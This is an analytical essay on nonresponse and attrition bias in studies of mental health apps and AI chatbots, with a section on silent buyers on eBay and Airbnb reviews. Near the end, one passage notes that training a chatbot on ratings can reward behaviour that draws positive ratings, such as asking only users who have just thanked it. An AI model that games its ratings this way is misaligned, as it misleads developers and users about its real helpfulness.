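The choice of variables changed the MindSpot results more than the choice of technique. When Karin and colleagues adjusted only for starting PHQ-9 scores, their three techniques produced averages of 6.9, 7.4 and 7.6 for the missing patients. Including the number of lessons completed raised these to 8.8, 8.4 and 8.8. Adjusting for age, gender, employment, relationship status or education, one at a time, left the average at 6.3.

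Some of these personal characteristics did predict who was missing. Among patients with tertiary education, 32% had no final score, compared with 40% of the others. But both groups improved by 48%, so giving more weight to the less educated group could not change the average improvement. Weighting by relationship status could not change it much either, because patients in a relationship improved more (50% against 44%) but were missing nearly as often as the others (35% against 38%).

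Nonresponse bias depends on the covariance between response probability and score, so adjusting for a variable can remove bias only if the variable helps explain both. The number of lessons completed helped explain both strongly, and starting symptoms did so more weakly. Patients who were more depressed at the start were somewhat less likely to respond at the end and tended to have higher final scores.

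A team that weights its mood survey by age and gender may therefore correct very little of the bias, even if the weighted sample matches its users on both. Usage records are more promising, and an app has them for all its users, including those who never answered a question.

### A partial check on the missing patients

All of the adjusted models treat the missing scores as missing at random (MAR). At MindSpot, this means that among people who completed one lesson, the 26 who answered the final questionnaire are assumed to resemble the 487 or so who did not, if their symptoms were equally severe at the start. The two groups may differ, because the few who abandon a course after one lesson but still fill in its final questionnaire could be unusually well or conscientious. Karin and colleagues call lessons completed a "nonignorable" mechanism, a term statisticians usually reserve for data missing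 not at random (MNAR), but their models do not allow for MNAR.

Nobody knows how the 2,430 missing patients were doing in week 8, but an earlier, smaller study from the same group offers some evidence. *Wish You Were Here* (Karin, Dear and colleagues, 2018) combined three trials of online therapy with 820 participants, of whom 138 had no score at the end of treatment. Three months later, 55 of the 138 answered a follow-up questionnaire, and their PHQ-9 scores averaged 8.1.

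The researchers compared this figure with each method's prediction. A model with no adjustment gave 5.9, which was much too low. Adjusting for lessons completed and starting symptoms gave 7.5. Carrying the last score forward gave 10.0, and carrying the first score forward gave 13.8.

Karin and colleagues concluded that the close match between 7.5 and 8.1 refuted MNAR. The match is good evidence that adjustment helps, but it can't rule out MNAR. The 95% interval around the 55 patients' average runs from 6.5 to 10.1, so the adjusted estimate could still have a sizable error. The other 83 patients never answered, and they seem to have been less engaged. By subtraction from the published counts, 42% of them had completed only one lesson, compared with 25% of the 55 whom the researchers reached. Participants as a whole also improved slightly between the end of treatment and the follow-up, so the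 55 may have been doing worse than 8.1 when their scores first went missing.

### Adding a penalty for silence

The data cannot show whether MAR holds, but analysts can test how wrong it would have to be to change their conclusion. Delta adjustment takes the missing scores as estimated under MAR and makes each one worse by a fixed amount, δ. On the PHQ-9, where higher scores are worse, this means adding δ points. The analyst repeats the calculation with larger values of δ to find the tipping point, which is the smallest δ at which the conclusion no longer holds.

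At MindSpot, the adjusted average for all patients was 7.2, and 36.3% of scores were missing. With a penalty, the average becomes:

average for all patients = 7.2 + 0.363 × δ

The best models in the 2018 study underestimated the recontacted patients' average by about 0.6 points, which suggests a modest starting value for the penalty. A penalty of that size would raise MindSpot's average only to 7.4.

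Suppose the clinic wants to say that its patients' depression scores fell by a third on average. The average started at 12.1, so it would have to end at about 8.1 or lower, which puts the tipping point at a penalty of roughly 2.4. At that penalty, the missing patients would average 11.2, somewhat worse than at their last report (10.4) but better than before treatment (13.1). The claim is fragile because this could easily have happened if some of them relapsed.

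A weaker claim, that the average final score for all patients was below 10, is much safer. The PHQ-9's range for moderate depression begins at 10, and for the average to reach it, the penalty would have to be about 7.7. The missing patients would then average 16.5, more than three points worse than before they started the course. Some people do get worse during treatment, but it is hard to believe that 2,430 of them did so by that much on average.

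The penalty can differ between people. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* applies the method to a survey of tuberculosis and HIV in which some HIV test results were missing. The researchers first used one penalty for everybody, then let it vary with what people had reported about their HIV status. A clinic like MindSpot could similarly set a larger penalty for patients who left after one lesson than for those who finished the course and skipped only the questionnaire.

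Eriksson's simulation shows that an estimate can be inaccurate even if adjusting for dropout barely changes it. Eriksson created 8,000 artificial patients, gave the treatment a true benefit of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and made dropout depend partly on the unseen final score. The complete-case estimate of the benefit was 1.21 points and the weighted estimate was 1.22. The true value was still within the 95% interval, so some of the excess may be due to chance.

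Eriksson then lowered the missing scores by δ in the treated group and by a third of δ in the untreated group. The estimated benefit disappeared when δ reached 7.2 points. Recorded differences between people who answered and people who did not were equivalent to 4 to 6 points, so a hidden difference of 7.2 was barely conceivable. When Eriksson repeated the exercise with a true benefit of 4 points, the estimated benefit disappeared only when δ reached 30.5 points, too large a hidden difference to be conceivable.

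Such checks are rare. Eriksson reviewed 61 studies that used patient questionnaires from medical registries and discussed how they dealt with missing data. One study reported a delta adjustment and none reported a tipping point.

### Dropout from mental health apps

MindSpot's 36% is slightly higher than the average in trials of mental health apps. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) pooled 169 randomized trials with 41,807 participants. By the end of the intervention, after about six weeks on average, 28.0% of people in the app groups and 23.7% of those in the comparison groups had dropped out. The reviewers rated only 47% of the trials as at low risk of bias from dropout.

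The gap in dropout of 4.3 percentage points between the groups would matter little if people left both groups for the same reasons. If everyone who dropped out was five points worse than MAR implies, the difference between the groups would change by only about 0.2 points. But the most common comparison group was a waiting list. People may leave an app group because the app is not helping them, which cannot be why people leave while still waiting to use it. If only the dropouts from the app group were five points worse than MAR implies, the app's apparent benefit would fall by 1.4 points.

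Losses in individual studies can be much larger. *Smartphone apps for mental health* (2025), a literature review, cites a study that retained 26% of its participants at the end of the intervention and 18% six weeks later. An older review of apps for depression, *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms*, found more dropout in larger trials and less in those that offered feedback from a person. A mass-market app with no human support would presumably have more dropout than the average trial, both because it has more users and because no person gives them feedback.

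Repeated mood check-ins lose data because some people leave and those who stay skip questions. *Dropout, Attrition, Adherence, and Compliance in Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (Astill Wright, Roe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 77 studies of people with depression or bipolar disorder. The studies lasted about seven months on average, attrition was 28%, and the people who remained completed 64% of their assessments. At those rates, only about 46% of scheduled check-ins would produce an answer by the end of a typical study (0.72 × 0.64). The true share may well be lower, since 17 of the studies did not report attrition and 20 did not report completion rates.

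Other recent trials have found the same two warning signs as MindSpot, severe symptoms at the start and little use of the program. In *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention* (2026), a workplace trial, people who dropped out had begun with more depression, anxiety and stress than those who stayed. In *Evaluating a Mobile Health Intervention (GUIDE App) for First Responders* (2025), the few app users who dropped out had used the app far less. The GUIDE researchers left all eight dropouts out of their main analysis because the trial still had enough participants to detect an effect. Having enough participants doesn't prevent bias, but leaving out the dropouts probably did little damage here because 107 of 115 people remained.

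Methods for handling missing data have improved slowly, if at all. Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, examined 176 trials published between 2011 and 2023. They found growing use of modern methods only after they excluded three unusually good early trials.

Researchers also still conclude more from their checks than the checks can support. *Cerina* (2025), a trial of an app for anxious students, reports that its analyses confirmed that data were missing completely at random. The same passage suggests that participants may have left because the app did not work or because they felt better, and in either case the missing scores would depend on how people were doing. In *Internet Attachment–Based Compassion Therapy for Adults With Chronic Medical Conditions* (2026), more than 30% of the data were missing. The researchers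 had planned to check their results with multiple imputation but decided that a mixed model made this unnecessary. They were partly right, since imputation with the same variables would also have assumed that data were missing at random (MAR) and would probably have given a similar answer. A delta adjustment would have tested how much the results depended on that assumption.

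## Studies of AI chatbots and who is left at the end

MindSpot's researchers counted everyone who started the course, so readers can see that a third of the final scores are missing. Some studies of AI chatbots count only people who answered at least one later questionnaire, so those who never answered again are left out of both the results and the missing-data figures.

### A study that required a follow-up answer

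Ash is a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, studied American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, recruited through advertisements on Meta. They have since updated the study with data up to September 2026, following people for up to a year. All five authors have ties to the company. Three are current or former employees, one holds advisor shares and one has received a research grant from it.

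The team reviewed 1,808 user records. It excluded 563 as potentially fraudulent, 344 people declined to take part, and 56 had technical problems. Of the remaining 845 people, 546 did not meet the inclusion criteria, which left 299. The criteria were a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 and at least one follow-up questionnaire. People who never answered a follow-up are presumably among the 546, but the main text does not give a separate figure for them.

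| Time since start | Answered | Average PHQ-9 | Effect size | Used Ash at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 299 (100%) | 15.5 | | |
| 6 weeks | 217 (73%) | 10.8 | 0.80 | 72% (weeks 5–6) |
| 10 weeks | 159 (53%) | 10.2 | 0.93 | 54% (weeks 7–10) |
| 6 months | 197 (66%) | 9.8 | 0.86 | 42% (weeks 11–26) |
| 12 months | 185 (62%) | 9.4 | 0.98 | 35% (weeks 27–52) |

In the first two weeks, 99% of participants used Ash. The later usage figures are based on a loose definition that counts anyone with at least one session in half a year.

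The effect size rose between weeks 6 and 10, but 58 fewer people answered at week 10. Some of the rise could therefore be a composition effect, caused by a change in who answered. If all 159 people who answered at week 10 had also answered at week 6, and the 58 who were missing at week 10 had averaged 12.3 at week 6, the average would have fallen from 10.8 to 10.2 without anyone's score changing. However, more people answered at six months, and the average did not go back up. This is mild evidence against a large composition effect, although people who were doing badly at week 10 may have recovered by then.

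The entry rule is harder to check. Suppose 400 eligible people start using a chatbot and 40 of them (10%) get worse. Only a quarter of those 40 answer a follow-up, compared with 80% of the others. Under the entry rule, the study would include 10 people who got worse and 288 who did not, so it would report a deterioration rate of 3.4%, about a third of the true rate.

Such a rule distorts the rate of a rare outcome much more than an average. If the people who got worse gained 5 points on the PHQ-9 and everyone else lost 5, the average improvement would be 4.0 points among all 400 people and 4.7 in the sample. The study would overstate the average benefit by 17% and understate the deterioration rate by two-thirds.

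At week 6, 5 of the 217 people who answered (2.3%) had deteriorated on the PHQ-9 and 4 (1.8%) on the GAD-7. Hull and colleagues describe these rates as far lower than those reported for people on waiting lists. That comparison is weak because another 82 participants had no score at week 6. If 30% of them had deteriorated on the PHQ-9, the rate for all 299 would be about 10%. There is no evidence that so many did, but it is possible given the reported data, and the 10% figure would still exclude everyone who never answered a follow-up.

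Statistical methods can do little about this. A model that assumes data are missing at random (MAR) can estimate later scores for someone who gave only a starting score. But the entry rule removes the starting score too, which leaves no data for the estimate.

Hull and colleagues relaxed the MAR assumption in part of their analysis because people might drop out when they do not improve. Their model grouped participants by how their symptoms changed and by which questionnaires they missed, and allowed the two groupings to be related. This can help with someone who answered at week 2 and then left, but there is no data on how symptoms changed for anyone who left before answering a follow-up. The effect sizes and deterioration rates also come only from the people who answered at each point.

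The team tested whether people's last recorded scores predicted missed questionnaires, which is a better check than the panic disorder trial's use of starting scores alone. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate for depression was imprecise. For a person whose last PHQ-9 score was five points higher, the odds of missing questionnaires could have been anywhere from slightly lower to more than twice as high.

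The paper uses "non-responders" in the clinical sense, for the 57% of participants who did not improve, rather than for people who failed to answer. Among these participants, heavier use of Ash over two weeks was associated with a slightly worse change in symptoms over the same period, but among those who improved it was associated with a better one. An analyst estimating missing scores from usage records therefore can't assume that heavy users are doing well, even though the MindSpot results might suggest it.

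Hull and colleagues reasonably argue that most earlier trials of mental health chatbots were small, short or limited to a specific population, and that researchers also need to study real-world use. Their study followed app users for a full year, a long time for this kind of research, and kept collecting answers from people who had stopped using Ash. At least 79 of the 185 people who answered at twelve months had not used it in the previous six months. The team also acknowledges that, without a comparison group, it cannot separate Ash's effect from spontaneous recovery or a placebo effect. But none of these strengths depends on the entry rule, and the team could have counted every eligible person who completed the first questionnaire and reported how many never answered again.

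### Random assignment protects only the starting groups

A randomized trial can separate a chatbot's effect from spontaneous recovery, because people in the comparison group also recover on their own. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways that nobody has measured. But the people who remain at the end are not necessarily alike across groups, since the chatbot may influence who leaves.

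Suppose a chatbot has no effect. The chatbot group and the comparison group each have 100 people, and in each group half improve by 6 points and half do not change. Twenty unimproved people leave the chatbot group because the chatbot is not helping them, and 20 improved people leave the comparison group because they no longer need help. Among those who remain, the average improvement is 3.75 points in the chatbot group and 2.25 in the comparison group, so the chatbot appears to add 1.5 points. Both groups lost 20% of their members, so comparing dropout rates would not reveal the bias.

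Differential attrition, in which one group loses a larger share of its members than the other, is easy to see. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, a review of randomized chatbot trials, aimed to estimate it separately from overall attrition. In individual trials, either group can lose the larger share.

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, a 2017 trial of an early therapy chatbot called Woebot, assigned 34 people to the chatbot and 36 to an ebook about depression. The chatbot group lost 9% of its participants and the ebook group lost 31%, perhaps because the ebook gave people little reason to come back. The researchers found no significant differences at the start between people who left and people who stayed, but only about a dozen people left, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

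In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 participants, the chatbot group lost significantly more people. By the one-month follow-up, 51 participants had dropped out. At the start of the trial, they had averaged 9.6 on the PHQ-9 depression scale, against 7.0 for those who stayed, and 11.2 on the GAD-7 anxiety scale, against 7.3. The chatbot group had therefore probably lost more of its most distressed members, which would make its final scores look better unless the analysis allowed for it. The researchers recognized the selection bias but did not ask people why they had left.

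*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* argues that chatbots based on generative AI may retain users better than older programs, noting that digital programs without human guidance can lose up to 96% of their users. It also cites promising effects on symptoms in the 2025 trial of Therabot, the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot. Better retention among chatbot users could produce the same imbalance as in the Woebot trial if people in the comparison group have less reason to stay.

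Researchers can also make attrition look smaller by excluding people after assigning them. *Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2022) assigned 301 people to three groups to test Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot. The team then referred 16 people to professional help because they were at risk of suicide and excluded 38 for missing more than half of their data. The paper reported that 134 of the remaining 247 (54%) gave data at the second measurement, which is 45% of the 301 people assigned. The two chatbot groups had 72 and 70 of the 247 people, while the control group had 105, so the chatbot groups may already have lost more people.

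Recruiting replacements does not solve the problem. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports that high attrition led to a second round of recruitment, which brought the study to its planned sample size. The added participants made the estimate more precise, but if they left for the same reasons as the earlier ones, the bias would have remained.

### How 2,539 participants became 981

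The 28-day ChatGPT trial that Phang and colleagues describe as a "981-user Study" began with 2,539 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and paid them $100 for completing the study. They divided participants evenly among nine groups, one for each combination of three chatbot versions (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) and three types of conversation. The average group size fell from about 282 people at the start to 109 at the end.

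Some of the 1,558 missing people quit. The researchers excluded others for skipping the daily task three days in a row, sending fewer than ten messages per session on average, taking more than 72 hours to complete a main survey after it was sent out, or not keeping to their assigned mode of text or voice. The 981 who remained had complete weekly scores because people with incomplete data were no longer in the dataset, so the researchers had no gaps to fill.

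Two of these rules probably affected the groups differently. The team disabled voice for people assigned to text, but for technical reasons it could not disable typing for people assigned to voice. Someone in a voice group who disliked talking to the chatbot could therefore type instead and be excluded, while a similar person in the text group would stay in the study. Fang and colleagues also note that people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time when speaking, so text users could more easily fall short of the ten-message minimum.

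The team argued that random assignment let it attribute differences in outcomes to the chatbot's design. That would be true of all 2,539 people, but among the 981, some of the differences could come from who stayed. After allowing for time spent with the chatbot, people in the two voice groups ended the study 0.04 and 0.03 points less lonely than those in the text groups, on a scale from 1 to 4. A small difference in who left could produce a gap of that size. For example, if one in twenty people who remained in the text groups had become 0.8 points lonelier, and similar people in the voice groups had left, that alone would create a gap of about 0.04.

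Selective attrition can also create a link between heavy use and loneliness, another of the study's main findings. In a hypothetical group of 400 people, half are heavy users and half are light users, and loneliness is equally common in both halves. If lonely people with little interest in the chatbot are the most likely to leave, loneliness would be more common among the remaining heavy users than among the remaining light users.

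| Type of user | At the start | Share who stay | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, lonely | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Heavy use, not lonely | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Light use, lonely | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Light use, not lonely | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Half of the remaining heavy users are lonely, but only 29% of the remaining light users are. A researcher who saw only these 170 people might conclude that chatbots make people lonely, although use and loneliness were unrelated among the original 400. Nobody knows whether this happened in the ChatGPT experiment. The link there could also exist because heavy use makes people lonelier or because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

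One safeguard is to keep surveying people after they stop using the product. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did this with companion chatbot users. Of the 439 who completed the second survey, 108 had stopped using a chatbot, and the main analysis included them with their use set to zero. The direct links of wellbeing with how intensely people used the chatbot and how much they confided in it were not statistically significant in the full sample, but became significant when the 108 were left out as a check. The paper reports that its overall conclusions were unchanged, since the effects pointed in the same direction and the total effects were significant either way. Still, a study that surveyed only continuing users would have presented these two direct links with more confidence than the full sample supports.

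### Trimming the group that kept more people

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and assigned 625 to go without AI assistants for either two weeks (306 people) or one day (319). A browser extension blocked the assistants. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, among other conditions. This screening limits whom the results describe, but it could not make the two groups differ because it happened before assignment.

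The team gave the comparison group a one-day ban partly to reduce differential attrition, but that group still lost more people. At the end of the two weeks, 263 people in the two-week group (85.9%) and 237 in the one-day group (74.3%) completed the survey. The gap may be due to money, because on top of the payment for surveys, people could earn $80 for keeping to the two-week ban but only $5.71 for the one-day ban.

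Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group during the experiment. Two weeks later, after people had resumed using AI, the difference was 0.16. Zhao and colleagues handled missing answers by fitting a model to all available scores, and checked the results with inverse probability weighting. The two methods gave similar results, but both assume that answers are missing at random (MAR), so the similarity does not show that the assumption holds.

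Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee proposed in 2009, do not require MAR. Suppose researchers assign ten people to a chatbot and ten to a comparison group. Eight answer in the chatbot group and six in the comparison group. Since the groups started out alike, about six people in each would have answered whichever group they were in. The chatbot group contains two extra people who answered only because they had the chatbot. Nobody can tell which two they are, so the analyst removes first the two best results and then the two worst:

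| Chatbot group | Improvement in points | Average | Comparison group's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Without the two best | 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Without the two worst | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The chatbot's effect on people who would have answered in either group is between 0 and 3 points. The share to remove is the difference between the two response rates divided by the higher one, here (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 25%.

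In the deactivation experiment, the share to remove is (0.859 − 0.743) / 0.859, or about 13.6%, which is 36 of the 263 people in the two-week group. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing the 36 loneliest or the 36 least lonely people moves the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations. The ban's effect could then be anywhere from a reduction in loneliness of 0.35 standard deviations to an increase of 0.15.

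Starting scores can narrow this range, because the analyst then has to trim only the part of later loneliness that those scores do not predict. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, starting loneliness and a few other variables accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in later loneliness. If the same were true here, the range would run from a reduction of 0.22 to an increase of 0.03. At the later follow-up, where 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered, it would run from a reduction of 0.29 to a reduction of 0.03. These rough figures ignore sampling error, but they suggest that the later result is less vulnerable to differential attrition than the first.

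The ends of the range are also extreme cases. For the 36 extra people to account for the whole effect during the experiment, they would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the rest of their group, after allowing for starting loneliness. At the later follow-up, the gap would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations. Gaps that large are unlikely, so differential attrition probably does not explain the whole result. But the effect during the experiment had a p-value of 0.028, so correcting for a smaller gap could still make it statistically insignificant.

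Lee bounds assume that being in one group rather than the other does not make some people more likely to answer and others less likely. Here, that means everyone who would have stayed in the study for a one-day ban and $5.71 would also have stayed for a two-week ban and $80. This is doubtful for someone who needs AI at work and could manage one day without it but not fourteen. Among people who completed the final survey, 81% had kept to the two-week ban and 92% to the one-day ban, so the longer ban was clearly harder to keep. If it drove some people out while the money kept others in, the two-week group has lost people like some who remain in the one-day group, and trimming cannot correct for that loss.

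## Silent buyers on eBay

An online marketplace records every sale whether or not the buyer rates it, so it can count the buyers who stay silent, just as researchers running a trial can count the enrolled participants who never answer. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) uses eBay's internal records to study what missing ratings reveal about sellers. Tadelis describes the main results in a later book chapter, *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*.

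An eBay buyer can leave a positive, neutral or negative rating, or none. The site shows each seller's "percent positive", the number of positive ratings divided by the total number of positive and negative ones. Nosko and Tadelis examined close to two million sellers and over fifteen million sales between June 2011 and May 2014. The average seller was 99.3% positive and the median seller 100%, and even a score of 98% put a seller in the bottom tenth. Yet buyers complained to customer service three times as often as they left negative ratings, so many bad purchases never affected the score.

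### Counting the silent sales

Nosko and Tadelis proposed a measure called effective percent positive (EPP), which divides positive ratings by all of a seller's sales, including those that nobody rated. Here are two invented sellers:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 125 | 200 |
| Positive ratings | 99 | 99 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 1 |
| No rating | 25 | 100 |
| Percent positive | 99% | 99% |
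| EPP | 79.2% | 49.5% |

If we ignore the rare neutral ratings, EPP equals percent positive multiplied by the share of sales that buyers rated. Since percent positive is close to 100% for almost every seller, EPP mostly measures how often a seller's buyers leave a rating. EPP averaged 64% among the eBay sellers and varied far more than percent positive did.

EPP does not estimate how many buyers were satisfied. If only satisfied buyers leave positive ratings, then:

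EPP = share of buyers who are satisfied × response probability of satisfied buyers

If satisfied buyers rate 80% of their purchases from either seller, then seller A satisfied 99% of buyers and seller B about 62%. But if seller B's satisfied buyers rate only half of their purchases, seller B also satisfied 99%. EPP therefore ranks sellers correctly only if their satisfied buyers are about equally likely to leave a rating.

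### Whether buyers came back

Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure against buyers' later behavior and found that people who bought from a seller with a higher EPP were more likely to buy on eBay again. These buyers could not have chosen the seller for its EPP, because eBay did not show how many sales a seller had made. They might still have differed from people who bought from low-EPP sellers, for example by being more careful shoppers.

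In an experiment that addressed this problem, eBay changed the search results for a random sample of buyers to give priority to sellers with a higher EPP. These buyers were significantly more likely to return and buy again than a control group. To explain this result, it is enough that silence was more common among the customers of worse sellers, even if some silent buyers were happy.

*Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine*, by Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis, provides a separate check by examining private messages that American buyers sent to sellers after paying in June 2011. The researchers searched the messages for words such as "damaged" and "annoyed", and counted a purchase as a poor experience if the buyer left a bad rating, reported a missing or misdescribed item, or tried to reverse the payment. Buyers had a poor experience in 4% of purchases without a message and in more than a third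 of those with a negative message. Negative messages still strongly predicted poor experiences when the researchers held the seller's EPP constant, so EPP had missed much of what went wrong.

The messages also missed about half of all the poor experiences, by a rough calculation from the published rates. These came from the roughly 85% of purchases that had no message. Some unhappy buyers evidently filed a claim or left a low rating without writing to the seller first. Others presumably did none of these things and do not appear in the figures.

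### Estimating how silent traders felt

Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, tried to estimate how many traders were privately dissatisfied. They collected data on 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002, when buyers and sellers could still give each other bad ratings. Buyers rated 68% of the sales and sellers 77%, and about 99% of the ratings on each side were positive.

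Having two raters helps because one side's ratings divide the other side into groups. Suppose buyers are either satisfied or dissatisfied, and their ratings look like this:

| Seller's rating of the buyer | Buyer rates positive | Buyer rates negative | Buyer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 2% | 26% |
| Negative | 32% | 12% | 56% |

In each row, the positive share divided by satisfied buyers' response probability, plus the negative share divided by dissatisfied buyers' response probability, must equal 100%. Many pairs of probabilities would fit one row alone, which is why Chen and colleagues computed bounds. Only one pair fits both rows, with satisfied buyers rating 80% of the time and dissatisfied buyers 20%. So 90% of buyers in the first row were satisfied, and 40% in the second.

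Dellarocas and Wood applied this idea to three levels of satisfaction, and had to assume three things:

- Each level of satisfaction corresponds to exactly one rating: positive for satisfied traders, neutral for mildly dissatisfied ones and negative for very dissatisfied ones.
- Traders either report their experience truthfully or stay silent.
- Once a trader's own experience is fixed, the other side's rating does not affect whether that trader posts one.

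They proved that, without restrictions on how people report, the ratings cannot reveal how many traders were dissatisfied. They dropped the third assumption in a more detailed model that used the date of each rating, but this model needed assumptions about how long traders take to post. It produced these estimates for buyers:

| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Chance of rating if the seller has not yet done so |
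|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% (95% interval 52% to 97%) |

On these estimates, nearly all the silent buyers with something to complain about were mildly disappointed, while buyers with the worst experiences usually spoke up. This differs from the 1,000-user example, where the users who feel worst are the least likely to answer.

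The 20.4% estimate is much less certain than it looks. It represents about 10,400 buyers, but only 163 buyers left a neutral rating. Much of the estimate probably comes from sales that neither side rated. These were 11.8% of all sales, compared with the 7.3% expected if the buyer's and seller's silences were unrelated. The detailed model can attribute the excess only to one side's rating prompting the other's or to both sides being dissatisfied. If buyer and seller sometimes both forgot to rate the sale of a $15 coin, the model would count them as dissatisfied.

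The study also gives reasons to doubt EPP's assumption that satisfied buyers are equally likely to rate every seller. Once a seller had rated them positively, satisfied buyers posted their own ratings at 3.3 times the previous rate. Buyers were also less likely to rate sellers with a long record. A seller could therefore have had a low EPP partly because it was well established or slow to rate buyers.

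Fear of retaliation kept some buyers from leaving ratings in 2002. Very dissatisfied buyers became more willing to post a negative rating once the seller had rated them and could no longer retaliate. eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings in 2008, and Tadelis points out that Dellarocas and Wood's method no longer works there. Nosko and Tadelis's data begin in 2011, so fear of a bad rating in return cannot explain why buyers in their data stayed silent.

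### Paying silent guests to speak

A more direct way to learn about silent customers is to pay them to answer. In *More Reviews May Not Help*, Fradkin and Holtz (2021) analyzed an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on homes with no reviews. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who had not written a review within about eight days of leaving. For a random half of the homes, the reminder offered a $25 coupon for a review.

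The coupon raised the review rate from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If it did not change the ratings from guests who would have reviewed anyway, the additional reviews averaged about 4.3 stars, with 49% giving five stars, 36% four stars and 15% three or fewer. Most guests who needed a small payment to leave a review were therefore fairly content. Dellarocas and Wood's estimates imply that nearly two-thirds of silent eBay buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied. The two results are compatible only if four stars counts as mild disappointment, which is plausible on a site where the average rating is about 4.5.

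The other 63% of guests did not leave a review even when offered the coupon, and their stays led to customer complaints more often than reviewed stays did. Guests who leave a review when offered a reward may therefore poorly represent those who still do not.

### What changes when the product is a chatbot

About 65% of eBay buyers were leaving ratings in 2016, down from more than 80% in the site's early years. Chatbot users rate far less often. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding chatbot, reports a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At such rates, small differences in how often users rate can matter more than differences in quality. Suppose one chatbot satisfies users with 90% of its replies and they click thumbs-up on 0.5% of those, while another satisfies them with 60% and they click on 1%. The EPP, which is the share of all replies that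 get a thumbs-up, is 0.45% for the first and 0.6% for the second, so the worse chatbot scores higher. Satisfied eBay buyers already rate about two-thirds of their purchases, so they could not rate at twice the average.

Silence is also harder to interpret. A user who closes a chatbot without rating it may have found what they needed, be in a hurry, or be too distressed to leave a rating. The distress may have nothing to do with the chatbot, so a service that mostly helps depressed people could have a lower EPP than one with cheerful users, even if it does more good.

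What users write gives some indication of how they feel, as it did on eBay. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) used conversations in which people had labeled their own messages, 17.8% of them as dissatisfied. Models that read the English messages scored up to 15 points above the 17.8% accuracy score expected from random guessing, but they still missed many dissatisfied messages or wrongly flagged many others.

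The biggest difference is that continued use is a better check on EPP for eBay than for a chatbot. Returning to eBay is reasonable evidence of a good purchase, because a satisfied customer has little reason to leave a site that sells almost everything. But people may stop using a chatbot because they have recovered, so a developer could find that EPP predicts continued use and still not know whether it predicts wellbeing.

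Dellarocas and Wood's method would need a substitute for the second rater, since chatbots do not normally rate their users. Usage records could divide users into groups, but the calculation works only if usage has no effect on the chance of answering except through how people feel. That seems unlikely, because frequent users see more rating buttons and are probably more used to clicking them.

EPP is most useful for comparing two versions of the same chatbot when users are assigned at random and both versions have the same rating button in the same place. Even then, a version could score higher because it makes satisfied users more willing to click.

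Sellers have the same incentive if they know the formula. Tadelis warns that they would pester silent buyers, which would produce undeserved praise and drive some buyers away. Nosko and Tadelis therefore recommended using EPP in search rankings without showing it to anyone. Dellarocas and Wood, by contrast, had wanted eBay to publish the number of silent sales. The Chinese marketplace Taobao records a positive rating for the seller if the seller rates a buyer positively and the buyer does not respond. Under that rule, seller B could have 199 positive ratings from 200 sales.

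The Airbnb coupon shows how much asking for reviews can change such a score. It raised the number of four- and five-star reviews by 10.9 for every 100 stays, although the guests had already gone home, so it could not have improved their stays. eBay can hide its formula from sellers, but a company that builds a chatbot usually chooses the score itself, and training that counts a missing rating as zero can favor behavior that elicits ratings, even if nobody intends it. The easiest way to gain positive ratings would be to ask only users who have just thanked the chatbot.

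## When the question is asked

A developer who asks for ratings only from users who have just thanked the chatbot is selecting both who answers and what mood they are in. Their mood can distort the score even if every user answers every question.

Suppose a user's mood is normally 5 out of 10. A daily chat lifts it to 7, and over the next two hours it falls evenly back to 5. A check-in at the end of the chat records 7, and one an hour later records 6. The user's mood averages one point above normal over those two hours, which raises the average for 16 waking hours by 2 ÷ 16 = 0.125 points, to about 5.1. Both check-ins are accurate, but a company that reported the 7 as its users' wellbeing would be reporting their peak mood for the day, not their average.

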